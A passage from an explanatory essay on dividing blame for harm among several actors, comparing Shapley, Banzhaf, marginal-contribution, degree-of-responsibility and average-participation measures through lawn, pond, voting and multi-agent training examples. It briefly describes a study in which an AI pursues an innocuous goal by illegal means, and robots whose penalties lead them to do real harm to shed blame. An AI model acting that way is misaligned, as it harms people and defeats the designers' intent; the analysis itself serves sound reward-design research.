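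Kwon and Zou instead put extra weight on small sets. Adding one example hardly changes the accuracy of a model already trained on many, so noise hides its effect. In their tests with 200 examples, correctly labelled and mislabelled examples became hard to tell apart by the accuracy they added once the sets contained more than about 150.

The reason to prefer one set size over another is different for harm. Small sets show how much harm an actor would have caused with little help, but they describe situations far from the one that occurred. Large sets are closer to what happened, but in them actors who could have replaced one another appear to make no difference. One of Kwon and Zou's weightings, which corresponds to coins that land heads a fifth of the time on average, assigns $200 of the lawn damage to the groundskeeper and $80 to each vehicle. The mirror-image weighting, with heads four-fifths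 of the time, assigns $560 to the groundskeeper and still $80 to each vehicle. The groundskeeper's figure changes so much because an open gate does no damage unless somebody drives through it.

### The marginal contribution

The marginal contribution puts all the weight on the largest set:

H(N) − H(N \ {i}),

where N is the set of all actors. This is the but-for test with an amount attached. It is also the basis of the difference reward used in training. If the team's reward is simply minus the harm, the difference reward is

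−H(N) − [−H(N \ {i})] = −[H(N) − H(N \ {i})],

which is minus the agent's marginal contribution.

The argument for the marginal contribution is that it compares what happened with what would have happened if only actor i had behaved differently. H(N) is the harm that happened, so only H(N \ {i}) needs a simulation. The Shapley and Banzhaf values also require the harm in situations where several actors behaved differently at once, which may be much harder to estimate.

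The marginal contribution also avoids disputes about the other actors' defaults. Each vehicle's Shapley share depends on whether the groundskeeper's default is to lock the gate, but the robot's marginal contribution is $0 in both cases, because the second vehicle would have ruined the lawn anyway.

The marginal contribution is the right quantity for deciding whether to change only one machine, because it is the harm that the change would have avoided. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that it is performance monotonic, unlike the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Its weakness is that the agents' marginal contributions may not add up to the total harm. In their simulation with four agents who all made the wrong move, the contributions added up to four times the loss when any one agent could have prevented it. When preventing it required at least two agents to act differently, every contribution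 was zero.

### Two conventions for the same measure

Some papers describe the marginal contribution as the last addition to a set and others as the first, depending on which table they use. In H(S), it is the harm an actor adds when it joins everyone else. In the dual table H*(S), which records harm prevented instead of harm caused, it is H*({i}), the amount the actor adds to the empty set.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the second kind of table, with best policies in place of fixed defaults. Data valuation papers use the first kind and call the marginal contribution the "leave-one-out" score. Applying the leave-one-out formula to a dual table gives the harm that the actor would have done by itself. For the robot and the $600 lawn, that harm is $600 in version A and $0 in version B, whereas the robot's marginal contribution is $0 in version A and $600 in version B.

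Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value is the same in both tables, since it gives every set equal weight. With weights that favor small or large sets, the result can depend on the table. Extra weight on small sets in one table is extra weight on large sets in the other, so the groundskeeper's $200 becomes $560 if an analyst keeps the weights and switches tables. The term "marginal contribution" can also mislead, since Kwon and Zou, like many game theorists, use it for the amount an actor adds to a set of any size.

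### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a measure, average participation, that is not a semivalue. Call an actor a contributor if it adds something to at least one set. In the notation of the dual table, a contributor's share is

[1 / (2ⁿ − 1)] × Σ H*(T) / c(T),

where the sum runs over every set T that includes the actor, and c(T) is the number of contributors in T. Anyone who is not a contributor gets zero. In words, take each group that could have prevented some of the harm, divide that amount equally among its contributors, and average over all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups.

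The case of the lawn with the open gate has seven such groups. Neither vehicle alone could have prevented any of the harm, but each of the other five groups could have prevented all $600 of it.

| Group that takes its default actions | Groundskeeper | Robot | Second vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundskeeper | 600 | – | – |
| Robot | – | 0 | – |
| Second vehicle | – | – | 0 |
| Groundskeeper and robot | 300 | 300 | – |
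| Groundskeeper and second vehicle | 300 | – | 300 |
| Robot and second vehicle | – | 300 | 300 |
| All three | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Sum divided by 7 | 200 | 114 | 114 |

The shares add up to about $429, which is less than the whole harm, but each vehicle's share is more than its Shapley share of $100 because average participation divides each group's harm equally among its members. In the group of the groundskeeper and the robot, the robot is assigned half, even though locking the gate would have been enough. Average participation also reduces an actor's share of harm that it caused independently. If two robots each ruin a separate $300 lawn, every semivalue attributes $300 to each robot, but average participation attributes $200.

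Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that it is the only method with five properties. Two of them are symmetry and a share of zero for anyone who is not a contributor. Another, average efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the average amount that a non-empty group could have prevented. The remaining two apply when the same actors are contributors in two cases:

- If every group containing an actor could have prevented at least as much in one case as in the other, the actor's share must be at least as large in that case.
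- If the amounts for one contributor's groups rise by at least as much as those for another's, its share must also rise by at least as much.

Average participation assigns less than the whole harm because efficiency, symmetry, the zero share for non-contributors and performance monotonicity are provably incompatible. Giving up full efficiency allows it to satisfy a limited form of performance monotonicity, in which an actor's share never rises when its behaviour improves, as long as the same actors remain contributors. It also never assigns more than the total harm, which the marginal contribution and the Banzhaf value can do. It doesn't give up efficiency altogether, because a rule that assigned everyone zero would satisfy all the other requirements while revealing nothing about who did what.

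Uncertainty is another reason to assign less blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that an agent should not receive more blame just because the investigator is unsure how it behaves, and they adapt each measure to guarantee this. When they added errors to what the investigator knew, average participation stayed closest to the shares it would have assigned with full information. The total blame assigned by the adapted marginal contribution fell to zero even when the errors were small. They point out that assigning zero to everyone is also perfectly robust, so robustness alone is a weak argument for a measure.

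The cost is that average participation can assign very little. In the simulation with four agents, some agents counted for more than others towards the threshold for success. The thresholds imply these totals, as multiples of the loss:

| Fewest agents who had to act differently | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
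| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. A designer using average participation as a penalty could multiply it by a constant, but no single constant would suit all four cases. For the penalties to add up to the full loss, the multiplier would have to be 1 when any one agent could have prevented the loss and 15 when all four had to act differently. If ten agents all had to act differently, it would have to be 1,023.

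## Where the measures disagree on the same harm

The measures are easiest to compare when a harm has a threshold, meaning that n actors all act and any k of them would have been enough to cause it. Both versions of the example with two vehicles on a lawn are of this kind. Other differences appear only when one actor is more powerful than the rest or acts after the damage is done.

### Threshold harms

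With a threshold, each of the main measures comes down to a formula:

- **Degree of responsibility: 1/(n − k + 1).** An actor is decisive when exactly k − 1 others act. In fact n − 1 others acted, so n − k of them have to change first.
- **Shapley value: 1/n.** The actors are interchangeable, and their shares add up to the whole harm.
- **Banzhaf value: C(n−1, k−1)/2ⁿ⁻¹.** There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of the other actors. An actor adds the harm only to sets with k − 1 members, and C(n−1, k−1) is the number of those.
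- **Marginal contribution: 1 if n = k, otherwise 0.** If the harm could have done without even one actor, no single actor's restraint would have prevented it.

If an actor knew the facts and could have refrained without giving anything up, its degree of blameworthiness equals its marginal contribution. Average participation is the fraction of groups that were large enough to have prevented the harm, divided by n.

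| n | k | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Marginal contribution | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/21 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 4/21 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |

The first two rows are versions A and B of the lawn example. An example from Baier and colleagues fits the fourth row. Three people are hurt in a car accident, and each of four bystanders could save one of them. The first bystander helps and the other three do not. If any two of those three had also helped, everyone would have been saved, so somebody dies if at least two of them hold back.

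The degree of responsibility depends only on n − k, the number of actors that could have been removed without preventing the harm, while the Shapley value depends only on n. The Banzhaf value depends on both n and k and is highest when k is near the middle of its range.

These differences become large in a vote. Suppose eleven committee members vote on a harmful proposal that needs six votes, and the default action is to vote against it. Members who voted against it add nothing to any set, so n is the number who voted in favour.

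| Vote | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 1/7 | 6/64 ≈ 0.094 | 0 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 | 252/1,024 ≈ 0.246 | 0 |

(Baier and colleagues print 1/4 for each winning voter in a 7–4 vote, but seven equal shares of one whole must be 1/7 each.)

From the 6–5 vote to the 11–0 vote, a supporter's Banzhaf value rises while the other measures fall. The Banzhaf value treats each of the other supporters' votes as a fair coin toss and measures how likely the supporter is to be decisive. In the 6–5 vote, a supporter is decisive only if all five other supporters vote in favour. They did, but the Banzhaf value gives that outcome the same weight as each of the 31 other possibilities, so the chance is only 1 in 32. In the 11–0 vote, a supporter is decisive if the other ten split evenly,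 which is the most likely result of ten tosses. Treating votes as coin tosses makes sense for someone designing a committee who doesn't know how its members will vote, but it makes little sense for an investigator who can read in the minutes how they did vote.

The Shapley value falls because more people share the harm, not because the vote was less close. If the same six people had voted in favour but one vote had been enough, each would still have a Shapley value of 1/6, but each person's degree of responsibility would drop from 1 to 1/6.

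In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015) created 170 voting situations that varied in committee size, the number of votes required and the pattern of votes. Participants held a voter more responsible the closer that voter was to being decisive. The degree of responsibility also rises as a voter gets closer to being decisive, but the Banzhaf value can fall.

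### One actor who could have done it alone

Now suppose a lorry and two light robots all cross the lawn. The lorry alone would have ruined it, and so would the two robots together, but one robot alone would not.

| | First robot | Second robot | Lorry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
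| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 5/42 | 5/42 | 8/42 | 3/7 |

The lorry alone or the two robots together would have killed the lawn, and all three drove on it. The lorry becomes decisive if one robot stays off the grass, and a robot becomes decisive if the lorry stays off. Each needs one change, so all three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley value also depends on how often each is decisive. The lorry adds the harm when it joins nobody or either robot alone, so its value is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. A robot adds the harm only when it joins the other robot alone, so its value is 1/6. The Banzhaf value gives each of these cases a weight of 1/4, so the lorry gets 3/4 and each robot gets 1/4. Every marginal contribution is zero, because the lawn would still have died if any one of the three had stayed off.

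The Shapley and Banzhaf shares are the same as in the open gate case, with the lorry in place of the groundskeeper. But the groundskeeper, unlike the lorry driver, could have saved the lawn alone. The degree of responsibility reflects this difference (1 for the groundskeeper and 1/2 for the lorry), as does the marginal contribution (1 for the groundskeeper and 0 for the lorry).

*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments that tested this structure on people. In the first, 83 students read about four chefs who had to produce a main course, a dessert and at least one good starter out of two. In one version, both starters failed, and so did either the main course or the dessert. The chef of the failed main course or dessert could have saved the meal with the help of either starter chef, while each starter chef could have saved it only with that chef's help.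 The other two experiments used teams playing a computer game.

| Experiment | Actor with two possible partners | Actors with one possible partner | Top of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, 83 participants | 6.09 | 5.43 and 5.44 | 7 |
| Game, 61 participants | 7.07 | 6.00 and 6.00 | 10 |
| Game, 40 participants | 19.08 | 12.08 and 11.87 | 20 |

People gave the actor with two possible partners a blame rating only about 1.1 to 1.6 times as high as the others', whereas its Shapley value is four times theirs and its Banzhaf value is three times theirs.

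Zultan and colleagues' extension of the degree comes closer. If there are several ways to make an actor decisive, needing n₁, n₂ and so on changes, they replace the count of changes with

N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …),

which is also the formula for electrical resistors in parallel. The extended degree is 1/(N + 1). The lorry has two routes of one change each, so N is 1/2 and its degree is 2/3. Each robot has one such route and stays at 1/2.

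### The drained pond

A contractor drains a pond and all the fish die. An hour later a robot drives across the dry bed. If the pond had been full, the robot's crossing would also have killed the fish.

The coalition values are the same as in version A of the lawn, since either action alone would have killed the fish. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are therefore 1/2 for each party, and both marginal contributions are 0. The robot's degree of responsibility is 0, provided that the model has a variable for whether the robot's wheels reach any living fish. In a similar example from Chockler and Halpern, Billy has already broken the bottle before Suzy throws, so her throw is not a cause and her degree of responsibility is 0. The contractor's degree is 1 or 1/2, depending on which contingencies the modeller allows, as Suzy's did earlier.

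Clearing the robot seems right because it acted after the damage was visibly done, whereas Baier and colleagues' two assassins fired at the same moment. Baier and colleagues' method can also clear the robot. They point out that the story of Suzy and Billy doesn't say whether Billy's decision to throw depended on what Suzy did. If the robot would have gone round a full pond, the contractor alone could have saved the fish, and the causal version of their measure assigns the whole harm to the contractor. If the robot would have driven straight through, the measure assigns half to each. H(S) cannot distinguish these cases because it treats the crossing as fixed.

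A defender of the Shapley value can reply more simply by starting the table from the state the robot found. The fish were already dead, so the robot adds no harm to any set of actors and its share is 0. To cover the contractor too, an analyst can split the events into steps, divide the harm in each step among the actors in that step, and add up the results. This assigns the whole loss to the contractor and none to the robot, and the shares still sum to the total harm. The equal split comes from the choice of starting state, not from the Shapley formula.

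But this reply fails when harm accumulates. In version B of the lawn, the first crossing does no lasting damage and the second kills the grass. If each vehicle's harm is measured from the state in which it found the lawn, whichever vehicle came second is assigned all of the harm. The groundskeeper is assigned none, because an open gate does no damage until somebody drives through it. An analyst could fix this by counting the lawn as partly damaged once one more crossing would kill it, but would then have to decide how much value to assign to that partial damage.

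### Properties of each measure

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare methods by the properties they satisfy. One of these methods, *max-efficient rationality*, assigns as much harm as possible without assigning any group more than it could have prevented. In version A of the lawn example, where neither vehicle could have saved the grass alone, it assigns nothing to either. In version B, it assigns the whole harm but allows any split between the two vehicles.

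The table gives their results for five properties and adds the degree of responsibility in two forms. One form uses only the actors' choices, each of which is either the real action or the default. The other uses a full causal model, which can include further actions and intermediate events. "No" means the measure violates the property in at least some cases.

| | Efficiency | Never assigns more than the harm | Symmetry | Null player | Monotonicity in contributions |
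|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf value | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marginal contribution | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average participation | Weaker form | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Degree of responsibility, actors' choices only | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility, full causal model | No | No | No | No | No |

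The threshold table explains the first two columns. When three actors were all necessary for the harm, their degrees of responsibility and their marginal contributions each add up to 3. When any two of the three would have been enough, their Banzhaf values add up to 1.5. Average participation satisfies only average efficiency, which keeps its total from exceeding the harm.

**Symmetry.** Max-efficient rationality fails symmetry because it can assign all of the harm in version B to one of two identical vehicles. The degree of responsibility passes if it uses only the actors' choices, since two actors who add the same harm to every set need the same number of changes. It can fail if it uses a full causal model. In the pond example, the contractor and the robot add the same harm to every set, but only the contractor has a positive degree.

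A **null player** is an actor who never adds any harm. A semivalue gives null players zero because it averages the harm each actor adds. Average participation excludes them by definition, and max-efficient rationality caps them at zero. Their degree of responsibility can still be positive in the full causal model, because the analyst may suppose that somebody else behaved worse than they actually did. If one starter succeeds and everything else in the meal fails, the other starter chef's failure adds no harm to any set. That chef's degree is still 1/4, because the failure would have mattered if the good starter had been bad and the other two courses good.

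Baier and colleagues describe a case in which an assassin poisons someone's coffee only because his friend, the victim's bodyguard, has already put an antidote in it. The assassin wants to make his friend look important. All the Halpern–Pearl definitions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, even though the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without it.

Semivalues satisfy monotonicity in contributions because their weights are fixed and never negative. Max-efficient rationality fails because it doesn't always determine a single split. Average participation fails because it gives each of a group's contributors an equal share of the harm the group could have prevented. It assigned $200 to each of the two robots that ruined separate $300 lawns. If the second robot had ruined a $600 lawn instead, the first robot's share would rise to $250, even though it would still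 add $300 to every group it joined.

The degree of responsibility passes this test when it uses only the actors' choices and the harm either happens or doesn't, because if an actor becomes decisive in more sets, the number of changes needed to make it decisive cannot go up. With a full causal model, it can fail. The robot adds the same harm to each set in version A of the lawn as it does at the pond, but its degree is 1/2 on the lawn and 0 at the pond.

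Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, give the narrower form of the degree a theorem like Shapley's. Their "actors" are the input features of a machine-learning model. They prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes in which changing more features never makes the outcome harder to reverse, the degree is the only measure with symmetry, the null-player property and three others. In terms of harm, the others are:

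- An actor who could have prevented the harm alone gets 1.
- An actor's degree depends only on the size of the smallest group it could have prevented the harm with, in which every member was necessary. The smaller that group, the higher the degree.
- Merging several actors never gives the merged actor more than their separate degrees added together.

The second of these is the hardest to accept, because it rules out giving the lorry more than a robot.

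### Over-blaming and under-blaming in a simulation

In Triantafyllou and colleagues' simulation, four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 travel through a graph, each choosing the upper or lower level at every step. The team gains a point if the combined weight of the agents on the lower level reaches a threshold, and loses a point otherwise. All four agents always choose the upper level. For thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10, at least one, two, three and four agents, respectively, would have had to choose the lower level for the team to gain a point.

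With a threshold of 7, the agent with weight 4 could have fixed the problem with help from either the agent with weight 3 or the two lightest agents together. The third experiment by Zultan and colleagues used a game with the same structure. When all four players failed, 40 participants rated each player's blame on a scale from 0 to 20. The table compares those ratings with each agent's share of the loss.

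| | Weight 4 | Weight 3 | Weight 2 | Weight 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Extended degree | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Shapley value | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.25 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
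| Blame rating by people | 19.25 | 15.35 | 13.35 | 13.00 | – |

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, average participation and the extended degree all rank the agents in the same order as people did, but they differ in how steeply the shares fall. People gave the player with weight 3 about 80% as much blame as the player with weight 4, and the two lightest players just under 70% each. The corresponding figures are 81% and 52% for average participation, 83% and 56% for the extended degree, and 43% and 14% for the Shapley value. The top rating was close to the end of the scale, which may have compressed the differences between ratings, but the Shapley shares fall much more steeply than the ratings did.

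Across the four thresholds, the degrees of responsibility add up to 4, 1.67, 1 and 1 times the loss. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, they never add up to less than 1, because if the smallest group that could have prevented the harm has s members, each member has a degree of at least 1/s. The degree of responsibility can therefore assign a team too much blame but not too little, while the marginal contribution can do either. Max-efficient rationality assigns exactly the loss at the first threshold and nothing at the other three.

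At the third threshold, the lightest agent makes no difference, because the other three have to choose differently to avoid the harm, whatever it does. Every measure in the table gives it zero, even though it made the same wrong choice as its teammates at every step.

Over-blaming can also come from poor information. When Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated Shapley values from a single estimate of how the agents behave, an agent typically received too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty about that behaviour. When they instead assumed the best joint behaviour consistent with the evidence, the total blame stayed within the true loss, but an individual agent could still get more than its correct share.

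### Whose judgement the verdicts fit

The psychological results don't favour efficiency. Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people don't divide a fixed amount of responsibility among those involved and are willing to hold several people fully responsible for the same outcome. They add that courts don't shorten a murder sentence merely because there were several murderers.

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value can both be lower than the responsibility a court would assign. Lagnado and colleagues discuss a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot an armed barrister, and each of three wounds would have been fatal by itself. Each marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The barrister's degree is 1, because the police would not have fired if he had not aimed at them. The inquest found the shots lawful, but if three murderers had fired them, a court would hold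 each fully responsible. Each murderer's degree of responsibility and Shapley value would still be 1/3, and each one's marginal contribution would be 0. The harm each would have done alone, H({i}), is 1 for all three, which matches the court's view.

The Shapley value suits an insurer, which has a fixed amount to divide. Shapley shares are steeper than people's ratings, but this is acceptable because the parties are settling a bill, not describing how blameworthy each of them was. The causal measure suits an investigator asking who killed the fish, because it takes account of the order of events.

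The measures compared here include only an agent's causal role, but other things also affect moral judgement. In the voting study by Gerstenberg and colleagues, people assigned more responsibility for unexpected votes, such as a vote against the voter's own party. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues model such judgements as a combination of the person's causal role and what the action reveals about their character.

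The missing factors matter when one of the actors is an AI system. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judge causality, blame and foreseeability after a person sets an innocuous goal and an AI pursues it by illegal means. If the harm required both the goal and the AI's choice of means, the person and the AI each have a Shapley value of 1/2 and a degree of responsibility of 1, whether or not the person could have foreseen what the AI would do.

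Rule-breaking causes a similar difficulty. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine a collision between two drivers, both driving below the speed limit. One has run a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the crash. The other would probably have avoided it by speeding. A measure that compares each driver's action with the best one available assigns blame to the driver who obeyed the law. Using lawful driving as the default removes that driver's blame but assigns none of the harm to the one who ran the stop sign, because stopping would not have prevented the crash. A regulator who wants to penalise the breach has to record it separately from the harm, as Du and Chen's accident verdicts do.

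## Whether a smaller penalty means less harm

A training penalty works only if it falls when the robot does less damage. This requires at least performance monotonicity, which means that an agent's share must not rise when it switches to less harmful behaviour while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. The Shapley value does not meet this condition, because of the same properties that make it attractive to an insurer.

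### The lawn and the flowerbed

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property. Their proof uses a small game in which two agents each pick one of three actions. The game fits version B of the lawn, where the grass dies only if both vehicles cross. Suppose the lawn is worth 2 points and the second vehicle crosses it. The robot can cross the lawn too, drive through a flowerbed and do 1.1 points of damage whatever the second vehicle does, or take the harmless path, which is also open to the second vehicle.

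If the robot crosses the lawn, the damage is 2. Either vehicle could have prevented all of it, so symmetry requires equal shares and efficiency sets them at 1 each. If the robot takes the flowerbed instead, the lawn survives and the damage is 1.1. The second vehicle's crossing now adds no harm to any set, so its share is 0, and efficiency leaves the robot with the full 1.1. The damage falls by almost half, but the robot's share rises from 1 to 1.1. A robot trained on these shares will keep crossing the lawn, because half of that damage is attributed to the second vehicle.

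The argument doesn't use Shapley's formula. Any rule with the other three properties gives the same shares, so a cleverer way of dividing the whole harm wouldn't help.

The marginal contribution, which isn't efficient, falls from 2 to 1.1 along with the damage. Average participation also falls, from 1 to 0.73, but a decrease is guaranteed only when the same actors remain contributors, and here the second vehicle stops being one. If the flowerbed damage were 1.6, average participation would assign the robot 1.07, more than the 1 it assigns for helping to destroy a lawn worth 2.

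Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested performance monotonicity in a simulation. Two agents steer the same vehicle across a grid of 64 cells towards a goal worth 1 point. Most cells deduct 0.01 points, some deduct 0.02 and the worst deduct 0.5. The first agent chooses the moves and sometimes ignores the bad cells. The second agent can override any move with the best one, but each override deducts 0.05 points. It plans its overrides using an estimate of how often the first agent makes good moves, and the experimenters varied the accuracy of that estimate.

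The second agent helps the team most when its estimate is correct, so a performance-monotonic rule should assign it the least blame in that case. The marginal contribution and average participation did so. The Shapley and Banzhaf values, which are identical for two agents, assigned it less blame for at least one wrong estimate than for the correct one.

The formula suggests that this happens because half of the second agent's Shapley value depends on how well its policy would have worked with a flawless partner. A flawless partner never needs overriding, so this half rewards the agent for overriding less often than its real partner requires. The experiment is small, and the agents did not learn from the blame they received, so it shows which behaviour a Shapley penalty would favour but not how quickly an agent would learn it.

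### Harm averaged over imagined situations

The same problem arises with fixed default actions, and it affects every semivalue except the marginal contribution. Let i be the robot, let a be the action it takes, and write H_a(S) for the harm when the actors in S act as they did, with a as the robot's action. A semivalue with weights w gives the robot the penalty

Σ w(S) × [H_a(S ∪ {i}) − H(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other actors. In H(S), the robot takes its default action, so this term is the same whatever a is. The robot can lower its penalty only by lowering

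Σ w(S) × H_a(S ∪ {i}).

This is an average of the harm over several situations. In each one, the robot does a, the members of S do what they really did, and everyone else takes the default action. Only the situation in which S contains all the other actors is real. The marginal contribution gives that situation all the weight. With ten actors, the Shapley value gives it a weight of 1/10, and the Banzhaf value gives it 1/512.

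A smaller penalty does not always mean less harm, as the drained pond example shows. Suppose the contractor killed fish worth 4 points by draining the pond, and the robot can either cross the dry bed, which does no further damage, or drive through a flowerbed worth 1 point.

| Robot's route | Total harm, pond drained | Total harm if the pond had been full | Average | Shapley penalty | Marginal penalty |
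|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond bed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Flowerbed | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley penalty is the average minus 2, where 2 is the constant from H(S). A robot trained on this penalty destroys the flowerbed to avoid a share of the blame for fish that were already dead. When trained on the marginal penalty, the robot goes across the bed.

A similar example exists for any semivalue that gives the real situation a weight p below 1. Suppose one option does a small harm ε in the real situation and none in the imagined ones, while another does no harm in the real situation and a large harm L in the imagined ones. The penalty is pε for the first option and (1 − p)L for the second, so if L is large enough, the robot chooses the first, which does real harm. The marginal contribution is therefore the only semivalue that ranks a robot's options by actual harm for every harm function.

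It also makes the difference between two options' penalties equal the difference in their harm. Performance monotonicity alone is much weaker, since even a penalty of zero for everyone satisfies it.

Starting the table from the state in which the robot found the pond also works here, but only because it removes the contractor, leaving a single actor whose Shapley value equals its marginal contribution. If the contractor is still draining the pond while the robot chooses its route, both belong in the table and the problem returns.

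Another defence is that the flowerbed would be a sensible choice for a robot that couldn't tell whether the pond was full. Crossing the flowerbed does at worst 1 point more damage than the alternative, whereas crossing the pond could do 3 points more. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) links minimising one's own responsibility to strategies that minimise regret, as this one does, and to strategies that no alternative beats in every circumstance. But a designer can get cautious behaviour without the Shapley value. If the robot can't see the water, training it on a realistic mixture of full and drained ponds makes it weigh the two cases by how often they occur. The Shapley weights depend only on the number of actors, so they don't reflect how often contractors drain ponds.

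Researchers on multi-agent learning have long wanted systems in which no agent can raise its own utility by a change that lowers the utility of the whole. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* calls such systems "factored". Giving every agent the whole system's utility is a trivial way to achieve this, but *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* warns that agents often learn poorly from it. The marginal contribution also makes a system factored, because it ranks an agent's options in the same order as the whole system's utility does, but it leaves out much of the harm the agent had nothing to do with.

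The inaction baseline of Krakovna and colleagues similarly compares the world with one in which the agent did nothing, but for a single agent. Their penalty treated rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt as a deviation from that baseline, so the robot put the vase back. The rescue's marginal contribution to harm would be negative, and the robot would lose that credit by putting the vase back.

### Two robots that both learn

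So far the other vehicle's behaviour has been held fixed. If its controller is learning too, penalties based on marginal contribution can leave both vehicles doing damage that neither has an incentive to stop.

Suppose the lawn is worth 1 point and each robot's penalty is its share of that loss. In version A, one robot crossing is enough to ruin the lawn, and crossing saves a robot time worth 0.4 points. In version B, the lawn is ruined only if both robots cross, and crossing saves time worth 0.6 points. A robot that takes the path always gets 0. The table shows what a robot gets if it crosses, when its penalty is its degree of responsibility multiplied by the loss.

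| | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, other robot crosses | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Version A, other robot takes the path | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Version B, other robot crosses | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Version B, other robot takes the path | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In version A, the robots together gain 0.8 by crossing and destroy a lawn worth 1, so both should take the path. But under the marginal contribution, a robot that switches to the path while the other still crosses gives up 0.4 and avoids no penalty, so "both cross" is a Nash equilibrium. Under the Shapley value and the degree of responsibility, each robot's penalty is 0.5, which deters both because it is more than the 0.4 each gains by crossing.

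In Version B, the Shapley value instead leads to a worse outcome than the other two methods. The best outcome is a gain of 0.6 with no damage, which happens when one robot crosses the lawn and the other takes the path. The marginal contribution and the degree of responsibility lead to this outcome because a second robot that crossed would be penalized for the damage to the whole lawn. The Shapley value penalizes it for only half, so both robots cross and their combined gain falls to 0.2.

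Mixing the two game-theoretic penalties doesn't solve the problem. If a fraction p of the penalty is the marginal contribution and the rest is the Shapley value, version A requires p to be below 0.2 and version B requires it to be above 0.2.

Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) explain in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* that when agents receive their marginal contributions to total welfare, an agent that switches actions changes its own payoff by the same amount as total welfare. The outcome with the highest welfare is therefore always an equilibrium. The same holds for the robots if welfare is the time they save minus the harm. But a worse outcome can also be an equilibrium, because an equilibrium only requires that no agent can do better by switching alone. In version A, total welfare is 0 if both robots take the path, −0.2 if both cross the lawn, and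 −0.6 if only one crosses. Both crossing is therefore also an equilibrium, since a robot that switched to the path alone would lower welfare from −0.2 to −0.6, even though welfare would rise to 0 if both switched.

Which equilibrium the robots reach depends on where training starts. In version A, under the marginal contribution, a robot does better by crossing only if the other robot crosses more than 60% of the time. Robots that start by choosing at random will therefore learn to take the path, but robots already trained for speed alone will both be crossing when the penalty is introduced, and will keep crossing. This is a realistic risk because Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robots plan the best routes for their tasks before any penalty applies. In version B, robots penalized by the Shapley value will learn to cross wherever training starts, because crossing is better for each robot whatever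 the other does.

In larger systems, too, improving the guarantee for the worst equilibrium can weaken the guarantee for the best one. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) studies agents that spread out to cover valuable sites, such as drones watching the edge of a wildfire. Each drone's reward depends on the value of its site and how many other drones are there. If the rewards guarantee that the best possible arrangement is an equilibrium, the worst equilibrium may achieve only half the best possible value. Other rewards can raise that worst-case guarantee to at most about 63% of the best possible value, but the guarantee for the best equilibrium then falls to about 63% as well.

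*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) reports that in such games the marginal contribution has the same worst case as giving every agent the total welfare, and Ramaswamy and colleagues put that worst case at one half. They also found that the conflict can be avoided if the drones know roughly the largest value that nobody is covering. The rewards can then guarantee 63% in the worst case and still make the best arrangement an equilibrium. These percentages apply to covering sites and may differ for harms, but the remedy is relevant to the lawn, because robots that could learn what a joint change would achieve would have a way to get off the grass.

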